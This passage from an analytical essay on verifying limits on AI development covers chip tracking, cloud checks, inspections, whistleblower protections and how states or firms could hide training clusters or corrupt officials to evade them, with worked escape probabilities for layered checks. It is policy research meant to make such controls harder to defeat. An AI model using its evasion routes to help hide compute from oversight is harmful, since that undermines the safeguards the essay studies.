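A state needs the same hardware as a firm but has better ways to conceal it. Its intelligence service can set up front companies and watch the staff, and a military generator leaves no record at an electricity company. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips each, if it already had the chips. They also think it could feasibly supply hundreds of megawatts in secret to a training run spread over many sites. They conclude that inspectors should track chips rather than look for data centres.

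One site with 5,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in six days. Sixteen such sites could reach 10^27 FLOP in a year if linking them wasted no computing power, and 32 could if it wasted half. Those 80,000 to 160,000 chips would provide 0.2 to 0.4% of the computing power expected to exist worldwide at the end of 2026.

Most states have no factory that can make advanced AI chips, so chip-making and distribution are the first chokepoints to stop them. They have to buy abroad, where sellers and customs officers may notice the purchase. But these checks sometimes fail, as the Supermicro case suggests, even when the buyer is already known. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports that universities already under US restrictions obtained the chips anyway.

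Neither China nor the United States needs to go through a foreign supplier to get AI chips. On Epoch AI's median estimate, China could make the equivalent of nearly a million H100 chips in 2028 without foreign memory, and the United States already has most of the world's AI computing power. Either government could also take chips from its own companies. The first serious obstacle for each is therefore the other government's ability to detect the project and its willingness to respond.

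Such a state can ignore licences, cloud checks and its own inspectors, but it cannot switch off foreign satellites and can never be sure that none of its engineers will defect. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would weaken one of the main threats a secret project can use against its staff.

A state could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors. A site with 100,000 H100e would then pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours but would need more than nine months to reach 10^27. Other governments would know at once, but their time to react would depend on how much computing a dangerous system takes. This is a good reason to set the limit well below that amount and to keep declared sites small enough that one seized site is not enough to train such a system.

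### How the chokepoints depend on one another

Unless tracking catches every new chip, the search for hidden chips has to continue indefinitely instead of happening once. At the present rate of growth, factories would add about 60 million H100e over the next year to a stock of 40 million. If 1% of that new supply went untracked, the missing 600,000 H100e would be nearly as much computing power as smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

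A production cap reduces that leak. If output were held at last year's level of about 24 million H100e, the same 1% would be 240,000 H100e. Tracking would then not need to be as good, and the two measures together are worth more than their separate effects suggest.

The search also protects the controls on factories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that any secret plant that could one day make adequate chips would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied. If inspectors can no longer find the data centres, the agreement will be in trouble before secret factories become the main problem.

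Cloud checks and controls on chip sales are each less effective without the other. A customer refused by every cloud provider can buy servers if their sale is unrestricted, and a buyer who cannot get an export licence can rent computing power, as Chinese companies did on a large scale until November 2026. The US rule against such rentals probably increases demand for smuggled chips, so an effective cloud check may create more work for customs officers and export investigators.

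Without records of computing use, a regulator that licenses developers would have to rely on what they report. Each cloud provider's bills cover only the chips it rents out, so the regulator would need both a central register of large rentals and inspectors at the sites developers own.

Monitoring large declared data centres can also limit what a small hidden laboratory achieves. Methods that work in small experiments often work less well in large ones, so a secret team would want to test its ideas on a bigger cluster. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters and reject methods that are new and relevant to frontier AI. The hidden laboratory might then be unable to make much use of its discoveries, even if inspectors could never find it. This fails if the team also has a large hidden cluster, or if it can disguise the new method as an old one. Scher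 considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research and a project no longer needs many people who might reveal it.

### When several layers fail together

Because every check can miss something, most proposals combine several. The benefit depends on whether the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer tries to hide a cluster in a country with a chip registry, a team that inspects buildings with high power use, and an office for whistleblowers. Assume, for illustration, that each would catch half of such attempts. If their failures are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

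Now suppose that in one case out of five the project has bribed an official who can edit the registry, cancel the inspection and read the whistleblowers' reports. In those cases, all three checks fail. To keep each check's overall success rate at half, assume that it catches 62.5% of projects when the official is honest. The chance of escape is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375³, or about 24%. The project is almost twice as likely to escape as before, even though each check still catches half of projects overall.

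| Number of checks | Chance of escape, independent failures | Chance of escape, one official can disable all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 4 | 6% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |

The chance of escape cannot fall below 20% while one official can disable all of the country's checks, no matter how many it adds. A fourth domestic check would reduce the chance only from 24% to 22%. If a foreign intelligence agency that the official cannot disable independently catches half of the projects that get past the first three checks, the chance falls to 12%.

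People can also try the same trick on two checks. The Supermicro defendants allegedly reused dummy servers from the company's audit for the US government's inspection. Both checks relied on people looking at labels and boxes, so the second added less protection than it seemed to.

An uncooperative government can block even more kinds of monitoring. It can refuse entry to inspectors, close its airspace to surveillance aircraft and order electricity companies to withhold their records. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. That is reasonable for a private owner, but a state can defeat both methods at once by putting its chips in a mountain with their own generator.

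To counter tip-offs and local collusion, Scher proposes taking some decisions away from the host country. An international judge, appointed with the host's consent, could approve search warrants, and inspectors could arrive at short notice. Whistleblowers would also need a way to report to someone outside their own government. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would jointly approve medium-sized training runs, so an evader would have to corrupt people from two rival governments. But the host must still let inspectors in, and MIRI's draft allows either country to veto an inspection of its own territory.

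Checks can also help each other, which the multiplication leaves out. A gap in the registry gives inspectors an address to visit, and a whistleblower can tell them which room to search. A weak signal may therefore be useful even if it would rarely prove a violation alone, provided that the agencies share what they know. But sharing may also let a mole in one agency learn what the others suspect.

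Even when checks are independent, the chance that someone evades them all grows with the number of people who try. If five separate projects each have a 12.5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%. That risk is acceptable for a rule meant to slow the average developer, but not for a ban that must never fail.

### What each kind of slowdown needs

A short national pause needs the fewest chokepoints. To stop large training runs for six months, for example, the US government would need an order to developers and usage records from both cloud providers and developers' own data centres. It would also need to stop frontier weights from leaving the country, or developers could resume abroad. Ansari rates cloud records and customer checks well suited to domestic regulation, and the records already exist. Chip factories and hidden sites hardly matter, since few firms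 would build a secret data centre to gain six months.

The pause would not bind other countries. If it lasted longer than the estimated American lead of about six months, the United States would have to secure foreign cooperation or accept losing that lead.

If a coalition wants to cap growth instead of stopping it, chip factories become the most important chokepoint. Members would have to limit the total computing power they produce, track where the chips go and keep non-members from buying or renting more than their share. They wouldn't need detailed checks on what each chip computes, and they wouldn't need to find every small cluster, because a few thousand missing chips would barely affect the total. The coalition might even be able to tolerate China's absence for some years, since the million H100e China could make in 2028 would be about 4% of a yearly cap of 24 million.

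A cap of this kind slows progress less than it may seem to. If methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the world's effective computing power would still grow about 4.8-fold in the first year, compared with 7.5-fold without the cap. To slow progress further, members would have to lower the cap or also limit the size of training runs, which would require inspectors at data centres.

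Stopping chip production is easier to verify than capping it. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate verified factory shutdowns as technically ready now, while inspections of working factories still need significant effort. They argue that a moratorium on new AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without any control over existing chips. This holds only if dangerous AI needs far more computing power than the world already has. They acknowledge that the plan depends on how soon governments act, and the stock of chips has grown a great deal since they wrote in mid-2025, which weakens the argument.

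A long global halt needs all six chokepoints, a search for hidden sites and limits on research. It has to stop firms, non-state groups and states at the same time, and keep stopping them even as better methods bring training within reach of smaller projects. Barnett and colleagues point out that if dangerous models already exist when the halt begins, governments would also have to control who runs and modifies them. Those controls would have to cover many more computers, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

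Governments could build much of this system before deciding whether to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the necessary laws, institutions and technology an "Off Switch", and argues that even people who doubt that a halt is needed should want the ability to stop. A chip registry is the clearest example, because it would also help enforce a coalition's cap and ordinary export controls.

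The most advanced controls, those built into chips, may come too late. Ansari estimates that chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough to impose them by about 2032 (pessimistically) or 2036 (optimistically). They need at least six years to develop and spread, so work that began in 2027 would finish in 2033 at the earliest. A halt that started before then would have to rely on inspectors, sealed power supplies and idle factories, which are cruder and would interrupt more of the permitted uses of AI.
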